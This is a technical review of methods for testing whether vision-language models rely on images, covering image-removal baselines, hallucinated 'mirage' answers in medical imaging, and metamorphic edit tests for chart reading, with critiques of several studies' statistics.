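Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p when it has the radiograph and p₀ when it doesn't. An answer given with the radiograph and one given without it, sampled independently, will differ with probability p(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p). If the image makes no difference and both probabilities are 0.8, the two answers still differ 32% of the time.

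The evaluator can correct for this by sending each input twice. Two answers with the radiograph differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two without it differ with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀). Subtracting the average of these two noise floors gives

p(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + p₀(1 − p₀)] = (p − p₀)²

The result is zero when the image makes no difference, and it grows with the image's effect. A model often becomes less certain without the image, so subtracting only the noise floor for the real image would count the extra randomness as image use.

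If the model always picks its most probable answer, the noise floor is close to zero. The evaluator should still measure how often a harmless change to the image, such as a shift of a few pixels, flips the answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that such changes flipped 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, so an evaluator who saw 10% of answers change under a more drastic replacement could conclude little about whether the model had used the finding.

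Random noise affects accuracy differences less, since it tends to average out over many questions, but accuracy differences hide gains and losses that cancel out. In the five-condition study, the original Qwen model got 14% of all the questions wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one. Some of those right answers were surely lucky guesses, but in other cases the real image may have misled the model.

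### Benchmark scores without the images

Evaluators can also run a whole benchmark without its images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, leaving the prompts otherwise unchanged. The models' accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of their accuracy with them. This ratio ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

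This ratio does not correct for chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep about 71% of its score.

On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without them and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than it scored without them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The figures may come from different runs.

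Asadi and colleagues' "super-guesser" is better evidence that a benchmark score can mislead. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. A high score on ReXVQA therefore can't establish that a model relies on the images. The result doesn't show that the other models ignored the images, since they hadn't had the same training on the benchmark's patterns.

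How evaluators remove the image also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they silently left the image out. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 subjects and the explicit request in 5. The researchers suggest that the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if an image were there. A simpler possibility is that the extra instruction made the model more cautious. In either case, telling the model that the image is missing can lead evaluators to underestimate how much of its score comes from the text, so silent removal is the better baseline.

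For a fairer comparison, one study removed every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was 77% of the benchmark. But three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49%, so many of the deleted questions may have required the image. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with their images. It would have scored zero by repeating the answers it gave without images, and about 20% by guessing again at random. The 15.4% is hard to interpret without running the model on those questions again with the images removed.

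Ahmed and colleagues compared their results with chance. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of their five models answered correctly without the image. If all five had guessed at random, at least one would have been correct for 70% of them. For open-ended questions, which have no options to guess from, the models' figure was 17.5%.

The benefit of including images varied widely by field. Images raised average accuracy across the models from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents, from 31% to 67% on chest radiographs, and from 61% to 74% on ReXVQA. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, accuracy rose only from 41% to 43%. Yet in tests by Asadi and colleagues, images raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the same benchmark from 38% to 78%. Ahmed and colleagues had limited most models to 128 output tokens, which leaves little room to reason about a difficult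 scan. A small gain from images may therefore reflect the test settings as much as the benchmark.

The most recent models also gain from images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results. Across all models, 35.5% of answers were correct with the images (11,102) and 21.0% without them (6,570). The benchmark's developers had already removed or revised questions that could be answered without the image, so the 21% shows how hard it is to write questions that require it, though some of those correct answers will be guesses.

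In pathology, *One state, many questions* (2026) replaced pictures of breast tissue with grey images and found that GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 46.0%, 12.2 points lower than with the real pictures (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 20.1 points). This is reasonable evidence that a current model depends on the image, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Answers about images that are not there

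Models often describe images they were never sent, which Asadi and colleagues call a "mirage". They wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

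Inventing an image that never arrived is dangerous in a hospital, where an upload can fail without anyone noticing. But this behaviour doesn't measure how much a model relies on images that do arrive, because a model could read every radiograph it receives and still invent one when none comes. *Mirage Probes* (2026) recognises that nobody can tell from an output alone whether a model ignored an image that was present, so it compares the answers with and without the image and treats the result as a proxy.

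Later models also answer when the image is wrong or missing. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black rectangle. It reported mirage rates of 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. The denominator includes the right images, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Counting only the inputs that called for a refusal, the rates are 76%, 92% and 97%.

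These mirage rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the responses couldn't see which image came with the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested a judge of this kind on replies that pointed out a problem with a wrong image from the same field, and it still called 71% of them mirages.

Miah and colleagues then asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. The mirage rate fell from 72.6% to 17.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 57.3% to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to use the image to classify it, so a model can have a high mirage rate and still depend on the image.

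Developers can also train a model to detect missing images, which weakens the blank-image test. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on normal examples mixed with blank images that it had to decline. Afterwards it never treated a blank image as real, but it treated 92% of wrong images as real. Its answers changed whenever the image went blank, which meets the formal definition of image dependence. An assistant with this training could pass a blank-image test perfectly without checking the image for fluid.

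With wrong images added to the training, the mirage rate for wrong images from the same field fell from 38% to 24% across four runs of the full method, but the model's refusals of good images rose from 3% to 15%.

### Combining removal with rewording

If a model can be consistent while ignoring the image, it makes sense to test both properties on the same questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan define them as follows, where q₁ to q_K are rewordings of question q and ∅ means that the model receives no image at all:

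consistent: f(x, q) = f(x, q₁) = … = f(x, q_K)

image-reliant: f(x, q) ≠ f(∅, q)

Each sample, meaning one radiograph and one question, then falls into one of four quadrants:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Inconsistent | Fragile | Worst |

The tests covered five configurations: MedGemma-4B, two versions of it with consistency training (one of layers 15–19, the other of all layers), LLaVA-Rad, and a version of LLaVA-Rad with the same kind of training. MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, supplied 98 questions, about half with the answer "yes". PadChest, from Spain, supplied 861, of which 81% had the answer "yes". LLaVA-Rad's results cover only 78 and 732 of these, respectively, because of differences in parsing. The flip rate here is measured per question, so it equals the sum of the Fragile and Worst shares. All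 figures are percentages.

| Model | Dataset | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | MIMIC-CXR | 42.9 | 31.6 | 13.3 | 25.5 | 29.6 |
| | PadChest | 81.7 | 9.3 | 47.9 | 9.1 | 33.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 | MIMIC-CXR | 20.4 | 21.4 | 13.3 | 58.2 | 7.1 |
| | PadChest | 43.6 | 2.7 | 25.6 | 53.8 | 18.0 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers | MIMIC-CXR | 4.1 | 17.3 | 2.0 | 78.6 | 2.0 |
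| | PadChest | 23.8 | 15.4 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad | MIMIC-CXR | 30.8 | 3.9 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 14.1 |
| | PadChest | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad, consistency training | MIMIC-CXR | 21.8 | 21.8 | 10.3 | 56.4 | 11.5 |
| | PadChest | 25.4 | 29.9 | 5.2 | 44.7 | 20.2 |

LLaVA-Rad on PadChest is the clearest case. It had the lowest flip rate in the study, at 1.5%, and 98.5% of its answers were consistent and stayed the same without the radiograph. It was also right 82.6% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy and consistency would have picked this model.

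Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that improving consistency tends to damage grounding. They cite a correlation of −0.89 across the ten rows between the flip rate and the share of samples in the Dangerous quadrant, and they recommend flagging any model for which that share exceeds 50%.

### How a perfect reader would fare

An assistant that reads every radiograph correctly and answers every rewording alike could still fail this rule. Whenever its guess from the text alone is also right, its answer stays the same without the image, and the sample counts as Dangerous. Its Dangerous share therefore equals the accuracy of its text-only guesses. If 81% of the correct answers are "yes" and the assistant always guesses "yes" without an image, 81% of its samples are Dangerous. Even on a dataset with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the share would be 50%, right at the limit.

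On PadChest, MedGemma-4B scored 42% with the radiographs and about 98% without them. The score without them can be worked out from the accuracy Sadanandan and Behzadan report for each quadrant, because if removing the radiograph changes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the new answer must be right. With the radiographs, the model was right on only 6.2% of its Ideal samples and 0.2% of its Fragile ones. Removing the radiograph changed its answers in both quadrants, so nearly all of them became right. It was right on 96–97% of the rest, where its answers didn't change. A perfect reader with the same text-only guesses would have had 98% of its samples in the Dangerous quadrant.

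Always answering "yes" would score 81%, so for a text-only score to reach 98%, the wording of the questions must have given away most of the "no" answers too, unless some labels are wrong. "Ideal" is clearly the wrong name for a quadrant in which 94% of the answers were incorrect. LLaVA-Rad's overall accuracy was 82.6% without consistency training and 61.7% with it. Its Ideal share rose from zero to 29.9%, which looks like an improvement, but every one of those answers was wrong.

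The sample may also exaggerate the effect of consistency training. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the PadChest questions a "flip bank". Their related paper, *PSF-Med*, uses a similar name for questions chosen because MedGemma-4B had changed its answer to them. Choosing the PadChest questions the same way would explain why the model's flip rate was 81.7% on this sample but 42.4% in *PSF-Med*'s analysis of PadChest. Almost any retrained version would look steadier on questions chosen because the original model had answered them inconsistently.

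Part of the correlation also follows from how dangerous samples are defined. They have to be consistent, so their share can't exceed one minus the flip rate. If the image made no difference to exactly 70% of the consistent samples in every row, the correlation would be −1, even though we could learn nothing about image use from consistency.

A fairer comparison uses all the samples whose answers stayed the same without the image, consistent or not. Their share also falls as the flip rate rises, with a correlation of −0.83 across the ten rows. But without the two most extreme rows, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, the correlation is only −0.49. The tendency may well be real, but five related configurations on two datasets are not much evidence for it.

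These objections don't undermine the LLaVA-Rad result. If a share u of yes-or-no answers stays the same without the image, the image can't have changed accuracy by more than 1 − u. For LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, u was 99.3%, so the radiographs could have added at most 0.7 percentage points. The model's text-only answers were right about 82% of the time, so a perfect reader of the radiographs would have changed about 18% of them.

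The radiographs did shift LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for "yes" and "no", but almost never enough to change the answer. Ahmed and colleagues define a measure that would detect such shifts, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's answer probabilities for two different images with the same question. It is zero only if the image never affects the probabilities. Computing it requires access to those probabilities, and a doctor who sees only "yes" gains nothing from a shift that doesn't change the answer.

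### Swapping in another patient

Another patient's radiograph, unlike a blank or missing image, is the kind of input the model was built for. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the image in each of their 4,497 samples with five randomly chosen others. Depending on the model and dataset, answers in the Dangerous quadrant stayed the same in 78–97% of the swaps, compared with 26–77% for the Ideal quadrant. A black image left 97–100% of the Dangerous answers unchanged. So the quadrants reflect a real difference in how answers respond to images, although the ranges for swapped images nearly meet.

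*PSF-Med* ran blank-image and swap tests on three models, using questions about whether a finding was present. It calls the blank-image test "text-only", but the model received a plain image, which one passage of the paper describes as grey and another as white. Random noise gave results within 2% of those from the plain image. CheXagent is another model for chest X-rays. The figures are percentages, and the flip rates are question-level.

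| Model | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's image | Accuracy | Flip rate, real image | Flip rate, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 66.4 | 30.8 | 71.2 | 18.2 | 44.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.0 | 19.6 | 74.8 | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| CheXagent | 71.2 | 26.4 | 68.4 | 28.1 | 29.3 |

*PSF-Med* suggests that MedGemma-27B owes some of its consistency to language priors, since it kept 85% of its answers with a blank image. That is plausible, but the swap rate doesn't settle it. If a finding is present in a share π of patients, a perfect reader changes its answer after a random swap with probability

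2π(1 − π)

This is 19.6% when the finding is present in 11% of patients, exactly the rate for MedGemma-27B, and 30.8% when it is present in 19%, the rate for MedGemma-4B. An evaluator can't tell from these rates which model reads radiographs better without knowing how common each finding was. MedGemma-27B was also the most accurate of the three.

With blank images, MedGemma-4B contradicted itself on 44% of questions, up from 18%. The radiographs had evidently helped keep its answers consistent, which a language prior alone would not explain. CheXagent's flip rate hardly changed with blank images.

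Random swaps include some replacements that should change the answer and some that shouldn't. An evaluator who knows the labels can separate the two groups, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, and compare how often the answer changes in each. The labels also allow a simpler test that requires no swapping.

### Comparing "yes" rates for a fixed question

For this test, the evaluator chooses one question, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?", and puts it in exactly the same words to the assistant with many radiographs, some with effusions and some without. The result is the difference between two rates:

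D = P("yes" | effusion present) − P("yes" | effusion absent)

An assistant that ignores the image can use only the question, which is always the same. It therefore answers "yes" equally often in both groups, so D is zero apart from sampling error, whether the assistant always says "yes", always says "no" or answers at random. An assistant that reads every image correctly has a D of 100 points. D doesn't depend on the share of patients with effusions, which removes the problem with the 81% base rate. There is also no noise floor to subtract, because random answers affect both groups equally.

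The pneumonia test by McLaughlin and colleagues can be read this way. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, accuracy is 50% plus half of D. MedGemma-4B scored 56% and 75% with two orderings of the options, which correspond to D values of 12 and 50 points. LLaVA-Med scored 50% on every wording, which corresponds to a D of zero.

The evaluator has to calculate D separately for each question. Suppose that 80 of 100 radiographs in the effusion set show an effusion, and 20 of 100 in the pneumothorax set show a pneumothorax. An assistant that ignores the images and answers "yes" to every effusion question and "no" to every pneumothorax question has a D of zero on each set. If the evaluator pools the sets, the assistant says "yes" to 80% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative ones, so it appears to have a D of 60 points, even though its answers depend only on the wording of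 the questions.

The prompts must also be free of other clues, such as the patient's age or the reason for the scan, that could let a model tell the groups apart from the text. The test needs enough images too, because with 100 in each group and "yes" rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the rates is about ±14 points.

A D clearly above zero shows that the model depends on the image and that its answers follow the finding to some extent. A D near zero is less conclusive, because the model might be ignoring the image or responding to something irrelevant in it, such as its brightness. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital, since neither kind of model can identify which patients have an effusion.

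Even a large D can't establish evidence dependence, because an assistant that relied only on chest drains would also answer "yes" more often in the right group.

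## Edits that must change the answer by a known amount

Comparing "yes" rates can't show which part of the image an assistant relies on. A more direct test would change only the evidence and compare the new answer with the correct one. This is hard with a radiograph and much easier with a chart. A program draws a chart from a table of numbers, so an evaluator who edits the table can calculate how the correct answer must change. The evaluator can then also work out in advance which errors the test can catch.

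### Checking how answers relate to each other

The approach comes from software testing, where testers often have no way to tell whether an output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily confirm that the route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. And if the route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total.

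Suppose a broken program returns 34 for every pair of points. It passes the reversal check because it returns 34 in either order, but it fails the addition check because 34 + 34 is not 34.

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe it as a necessary condition for correctness, so breaking the rule reveals a fault but obeying it doesn't prove that an output is right. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) gives the general form:

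f(g(x)) = h(f(x))

Here g is the edit to the input and h is the required change in the output. *HOMRS* (2021) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. If g adds π to the angle, h must reverse the sign, since sin(x + π) = −sin(x).

The relation is a consistency test if h leaves the output unchanged and an equivariance test if h changes it. Consistency tests are easier to write for photographs. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) uses six relations, such as rotating an underwater picture by up to five degrees, and all six require the answer to stay the same.

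### Measuring the response to a data edit

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) worked out the theory of equivariance tests for charts in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*. Suppose a bar chart comes with the question "What were the sales in March?", and the right answer is a. The evaluator edits the data, redraws the chart in the same style and asks the same question. The function φ maps the original right answer to the new one. If the edit doubles every value, φ(a) = 2a.

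Call the model's answer to the original chart y and its answer to the edited chart y′. A model that reads both charts correctly will satisfy y′ = φ(y). The residual measures how far it departs from this:

r = d(y′, φ(y))

For numbers, d is the relative error. For labels, d is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The residual compares the model's second answer with its first, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answer. The Equivariance-Consistency Score is the share of edits for which the residual stays within a tolerance, which Khanbayov and Kurban set at 5% for numbers and zero for labels. A low score flags the model's answer as unreliable.

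To pass a numerical edit test, a model must change its answer by the right amount when the data change but the question doesn't. Barring coincidence, it can do this only if its answer depends on the evidence. Its answers can still be wrong, because an error that is the same before and after the edit doesn't affect the difference between them.

### Why some errors are invisible

Let e be the function that turns the right answer into the one the model gives, so a perfect reader has e(a) = a. Khanbayov and Kurban call an error systematic if e doesn't depend on the chart's style. They also assume that e stays the same after the edit. Their main result then takes four steps:

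1. On the original chart, the model answers e(a).
2. After the edit the right answer is φ(a), so the model answers e(φ(a)).
3. The test applies the required change to the model's first answer, so it expects φ(e(a)).
4. The residual is therefore d(e(φ(a)), φ(e(a))), which is zero exactly when e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

The last condition means that e and φ commute, so making the error and then the change gives the same result as making them in the reverse order. An edit cannot detect a systematic error that commutes with the edit's effect on the answer, but it detects any other systematic error whose residual exceeds the tolerance.

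In a consistency test the right answer stays the same, so φ(a) = a. Both sides of the condition then reduce to e(a), so it holds for any e. A consistency test therefore cannot detect a systematic error, however many times the evaluator restyles the chart or rewords the question. Examples of systematic errors include the assistant that always answers "yes" and a model that reads every bar five units too high.

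A suite of edits misses an error only if the error commutes with every edit. Adding an edit can therefore shrink the set of undetected errors but never enlarge it. Adding a consistency test doesn't rule out any systematic errors, because they all commute with it, but it can detect unsystematic ones, such as a misreading that occurs only with certain colours.

Writing down the undetected errors is useful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* that choosing the smallest complete set of metamorphic relations is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. But for some kinds of chart error, the commutation condition gives the answer in a few lines of algebra.

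### Two edits for every affine error

An affine error has the form e(a) = αa + β. It covers a fixed offset (α = 1), a fixed percentage (β = 0) and any mixture of the two. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two edits are enough to detect all of them. One edit multiplies the data by a number c other than 1. Subtracting the expected answer from the model's answer gives

e(ca) − c·e(a) = (αca + β) − (cαa + cβ) = β(1 − c)

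The other edit adds a number δ other than 0:

e(a + δ) − [e(a) + δ] = (αa + αδ + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1)

The first difference is zero only if β = 0, and the second only if α = 1. Passing both edits therefore requires e(a) = a, which means there is no error. The true value a cancels out of both results, so the proof holds for any chart.

Both edits are necessary. Multiplying misses an error that is purely a percentage, and adding misses one that is purely an offset. Suppose a model reads every value 5 too high and the true value is 40:

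| Edit | True value | Model's answer | Expected answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45 | | |
| New colours and fonts | 40 | 45 | 45 | Passes |
| Add 10 | 50 | 55 | 55 | Passes |
| Double | 80 | 85 | 90 | Fails by 5.6% |

A model that ignores the chart and always answers 45 also makes an affine error, with α = 0 and β = 45. Restyling the chart can't expose it, but doubling the chart's values does, because the answer should become 90 and the model still answers 45. Doubling exposes every constant answer except 0, which the evaluator can expose by adding 10 to the values instead.

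The proof assumes that the test has no tolerance, and a tolerance of 5% lets some sizeable errors through. If the model adds 4 to every value, it reads 40 as 44. Doubling the value to 80 then produces a reading of 84 instead of the expected 88, a gap of 4.5%, so the error passes. Halving the value to 20 would have caught the error, because the reading would be 24 instead of the expected 22, a gap of 9.1%.

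A model that reads everything 10% too high also turns 40 into 44. Doubling can't detect this error at any tolerance. Adding 10 gives 55 against an expected 54, a gap of only 1.9%, so the error passes both edits even though the suite looks complete. Adding 100 instead would expose it (154 against 144, or 6.9%), so evaluators need to choose the size of the edits based on the tolerance.

### Swapping labels and rotating them

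Many chart questions ask for a label, such as "Which region had the highest sales?" Suppose there are six regions, A to F, and the model mixes up their names in a fixed way, so that e rearranges the six labels. There are 720 possible arrangements, including the correct one.

The evaluator might swap the labels A and B on the chart, so that a right answer of A becomes B, a right answer of B becomes A, and any other stays the same. An error commutes with this swap only if it keeps A and B within their pair. If the model read A as C, commuting would require it to read B as C too, because the swap doesn't affect C, but a rearrangement can't send two labels to the same place. So the model either reads A and B correctly or confuses them with each other, and it can rearrange the other four labels in any of 24 ways. The swap therefore cannot detect 2 × 24 = 48 arrangements, including the confusion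 of A with B that it might seem designed to find.

The evaluator can instead rotate all the labels, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and so on, with F becoming A. If an error commutes with this rotation, how the model reads A determines how it reads every other label. A model that reads A as C must read B as D, C as E and so on. The model can read A in six ways, so only six arrangements go undetected. Both counts include the correct arrangement, which leaves 47 undetectable errors for the swap and 5 for the rotation.

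For m labels, the swap leaves 2(m − 2)! undetected and the rotation leaves m. The rotation therefore leaves fewer with five or more labels, the two are equal with four, and the swap leaves fewer with three (2 against 3).

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a suite of swaps is incomplete if it keeps swapping the same pair, but their summary claims this of every suite of swaps. A suite that swaps different pairs can catch every rearrangement of the labels. For six labels, the four swaps A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F are enough. A rearrangement that passes the A–B swap keeps A and B within that pair, and one that passes the B–C swap keeps B and C within theirs. If it passes both, the model must read B as B, and therefore A and C correctly as well. The other two swaps settle D, E and F in the same way.

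Using both a swap and a rotation takes fewer edits. Khanbayov and Kurban report that, with five labels, one swap and one rotation detect every rearrangement if the evaluator tests them separately. Applying both to the same chart as a single edit would leave three errors undetected.

One experiment compared the two kinds of edit on 150 charts with six labels. The swap flagged 8 of the label errors (5.3%) and the rotation flagged 66 (44.0%). The rotation caught 60 errors that the swap missed, and the swap caught two that the rotation missed.

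This eightfold gain seems to equal 48 divided by 6 only by coincidence, although the paper presents it as matching the theory. The 48 and 6 are counts of the errors each edit misses, and they don't reflect how often models make each error. If all 719 errors were equally common, the swap would catch 93% of them and the rotation 99%. The gap more likely arises because a swap changes only two of the six labels, so it often affects neither the right answer nor the model's answer.

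The rotation still missed more than half of the errors. Some of them may have been mistakes about bars rather than labels. Suppose the model wrongly picks the third bar as the tallest and then reads its label correctly. After any relabelling, it would pick the third bar again and give the new label, which is the change the test requires, so no swap or rotation can detect the error. The theory doesn't rule this out, because the error depends on the bar's position, and e therefore changes when the labels move.

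### How well the edits worked

The main experiment tested three open models on synthetic charts of six types. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model, answered questions about 900 charts, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B each answered questions about 1,500. Khanbayov and Kurban compared the equivariance score with a consistency score from their companion paper, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026). For the consistency score, they drew each chart in eight styles and recorded the share of answers that matched the most common answer. They then singled out "blind" errors, wrong answers with a consistency score of at least 75%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 97 blind errors, about a third of all its wrong answers.

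Each chart received up to three edits. One changed only the axis range, which leaves the correct answer the same, so it served as a control.

| Edit | Required change in the answer | Blind errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a series | Multiplied by the same number | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Add to a series | Increased by the same amount | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Delete the largest item | The runner-up | 4 of 24 (17%) |
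| Swap two labels | The other label of the pair | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the axis range | None | 13 of 97 (13%) |

The numerical edits did far better than the swap and the control, as Khanbayov and Kurban had predicted before measuring. The difference was statistically significant on all three models.

If the errors had been systematic, the control should have detected nothing. The 13 detections mean that the model's misreadings sometimes depended on the axis range, so e was not the same before and after the edit. Some detections by the other edits probably have the same cause. Changes in difficulty may also have contributed. The models were 4 to 8 points more accurate on charts with an added amount, and 7 to 13 points more accurate when the largest item was missing. A model that misread the original and then got an easier chart right would leave a residual for a reason unrelated to commutation.

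Overall, the equivariance score flagged 53.6% of the main model's blind errors, at a threshold where it also flagged 14% of correct answers. At the same false-alarm rate, the probability that the model assigned to its own words flagged 25.8%. The consistency score flagged none, but only because the blind errors were selected for having high consistency scores. A fairer comparison is a method that changed the style and wording together and measured how much the answers varied. It also flagged none, but its sample contained only ten blind errors.

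Most of the blind errors that the equivariance score flagged were on pie charts. It flagged all 37 of the blind errors on those charts, but only 1 of the 30 on grouped bar charts. An evaluator who tested a model mainly on grouped bars would have found the method almost useless.

For 28.9% of the blind errors (28 of 97), no edit produced a residual. About another 17.5% failed at least one edit, but too few edits to be flagged. This happens because the score is an average across edits. The model that reads 40 as 45 passes the axis change and the addition but fails the doubling, so it scores 0.67, well above the threshold of 0.5. In a test on two of the three sets of charts, raising the threshold to 0.7 increased detection from 50.0% to 69.0% and false alarms from 4.0% to 13.8%. The 4.0% is hard to reconcile with the 14% that the main results give for the 0.5 threshold. Flagging any answer that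 fails a single edit would preserve the guarantee for affine errors but cause more false alarms.

The score also separated right from wrong answers in general better than consistency did, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.788. Some of the paper's text reverses this ranking, but its results table clearly supports it. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.906 but caught no more blind errors. This fits the theory that consistency tests help only with errors that aren't systematic.

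To avoid selecting errors by their consistency, Khanbayov and Kurban also sorted 200 wrong answers by hand, labelling 151 as affine errors and 49 as permutations of labels. The edits detected 92.1% of the affine group and 29.8% of the permutations. But any single wrong number fits some affine error. If a model reads 40 as 45, for example, the error could be an offset of 5 or an excess of 12.5%. The detection rates are good evidence that the edits work better on numbers than on labels, but the sorting is weak evidence that real misreadings follow a consistent affine rule across charts.

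### Real charts and newer models

These methods require the data behind a chart, which published charts rarely include. In a pilot with ChartQA, a set of questions about real charts, Khanbayov and Kurban had one model extract the numbers, redrew each chart and doubled its values. Extraction succeeded for 218 of 230 suitable questions. Two old models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, failed to double their answers on 47.5% and 22.0% of them, respectively.

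In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) edited real charts on a larger scale and tested more recent models. A VLM converted each chart into a table and plotting code, with human review of the difficult cases, and this worked for 321 of 335 charts. They then generated ten versions of each chart with new data and used a program to calculate the correct answers. Unlike the equivariance score, their test compares each new answer with the correct one, so it detects proportional errors.

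On ChartMuseum, the set with the most visual questions, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% on the original charts, 71.8% on redrawn charts with the same data, and 55.4% on charts with new data. Redrawing therefore can't explain the drop. On ChartQA, its score fell only from 92.7% to 91.6%.

A wrong answer to an edited chart can be "stale", repeating the answer to the original chart, or "noisy", changing to a different wrong answer. A model that remembers a chart or guesses from the question would be expected to give stale answers. When commercial models had answered the original ChartMuseum question correctly, 57.9% of their answers to the edited chart were correct, 32.7% were noisy and 9.4% were stale. On ChartQA, only 0.5% were stale. So these models usually respond to the new data, and fail mostly by misreading it. Some edited charts were also harder than the originals. In one, the axis no longer showed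 the label for the correct month, so the model had to infer it.

### When a required change adds little

Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, found much less benefit from edits that should change the answer. They tested five small language models on math word problems without images. Each problem came with one edited version that should keep the same answer and usually another that should change it, for example by reversing a comparison. Adding a redundant clause changed 71.8% of the wrong answers and 8.9% of the right ones, so inconsistency was a good sign of error. When the answer should have changed, it stayed the same in nearly equal shares of cases, 11.4% for wrong answers and 10.3% for right ones. Features based on the required change had an AUROC of 0.516 by themselves, barely better than chance.

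This result shows that equivariance tests aren't always the better choice. If most of a model's errors are unstable, a consistency test will find them with less effort. The result doesn't contradict the theory of exact edits, though. Jung and Chang's test counted a failure only if the answer stayed the same, so a model could pass by replacing one wrong number with another. Some edits were also faulty, since doubling a quantity that the solution doesn't use leaves the right answer unchanged.

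The best edit also depends on the kind of error. Swapping labels detected 52.5% of the blind errors on InternVL2-8B, but 6% on the main model. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a 2011 study by Xie and colleagues of classifiers that did not use images, in which permuting labels found the most faults and affine edits were among the least useful. Researchers can use the theory to identify the errors that an edit will miss, but they need data to find out how common those errors are.

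### Why scans and street scenes are harder

Exact edits are possible on charts because code controls every element of the picture, as *Learning More from Less* (2026) notes. Radiographs aren't generated by code, so to double the volume of a pleural effusion, an evaluator would have to know what twice as much fluid would look like in that patient. Khanbayov and Kurban observe in their companion paper that even for ordinary photographs, an edit is only assumed to preserve the meaning.

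Counting questions come closest to charts, since an evaluator can add a leg to a picture of an animal and know the new total, as in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). For most questions about photographs, the evaluator can't even be sure that an edit should change the answer. For example, a car is still recognisable as a car with its headlights hidden (*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, 2026).

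Driving poses a similar problem. *DeepTest* (2017) tested steering models by adding rain, blur and other changes that should barely affect the steering angle. Requiring identical angles produced false alarms, while a looser rule risked missing real errors. Edits that should change the angle are harder to check, because the correct change depends on the car's speed, the road and everything else nearby. Mirroring is one of the few edits whose effect on the correct answer is known exactly, because it swaps left and right. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) uses it on videos.

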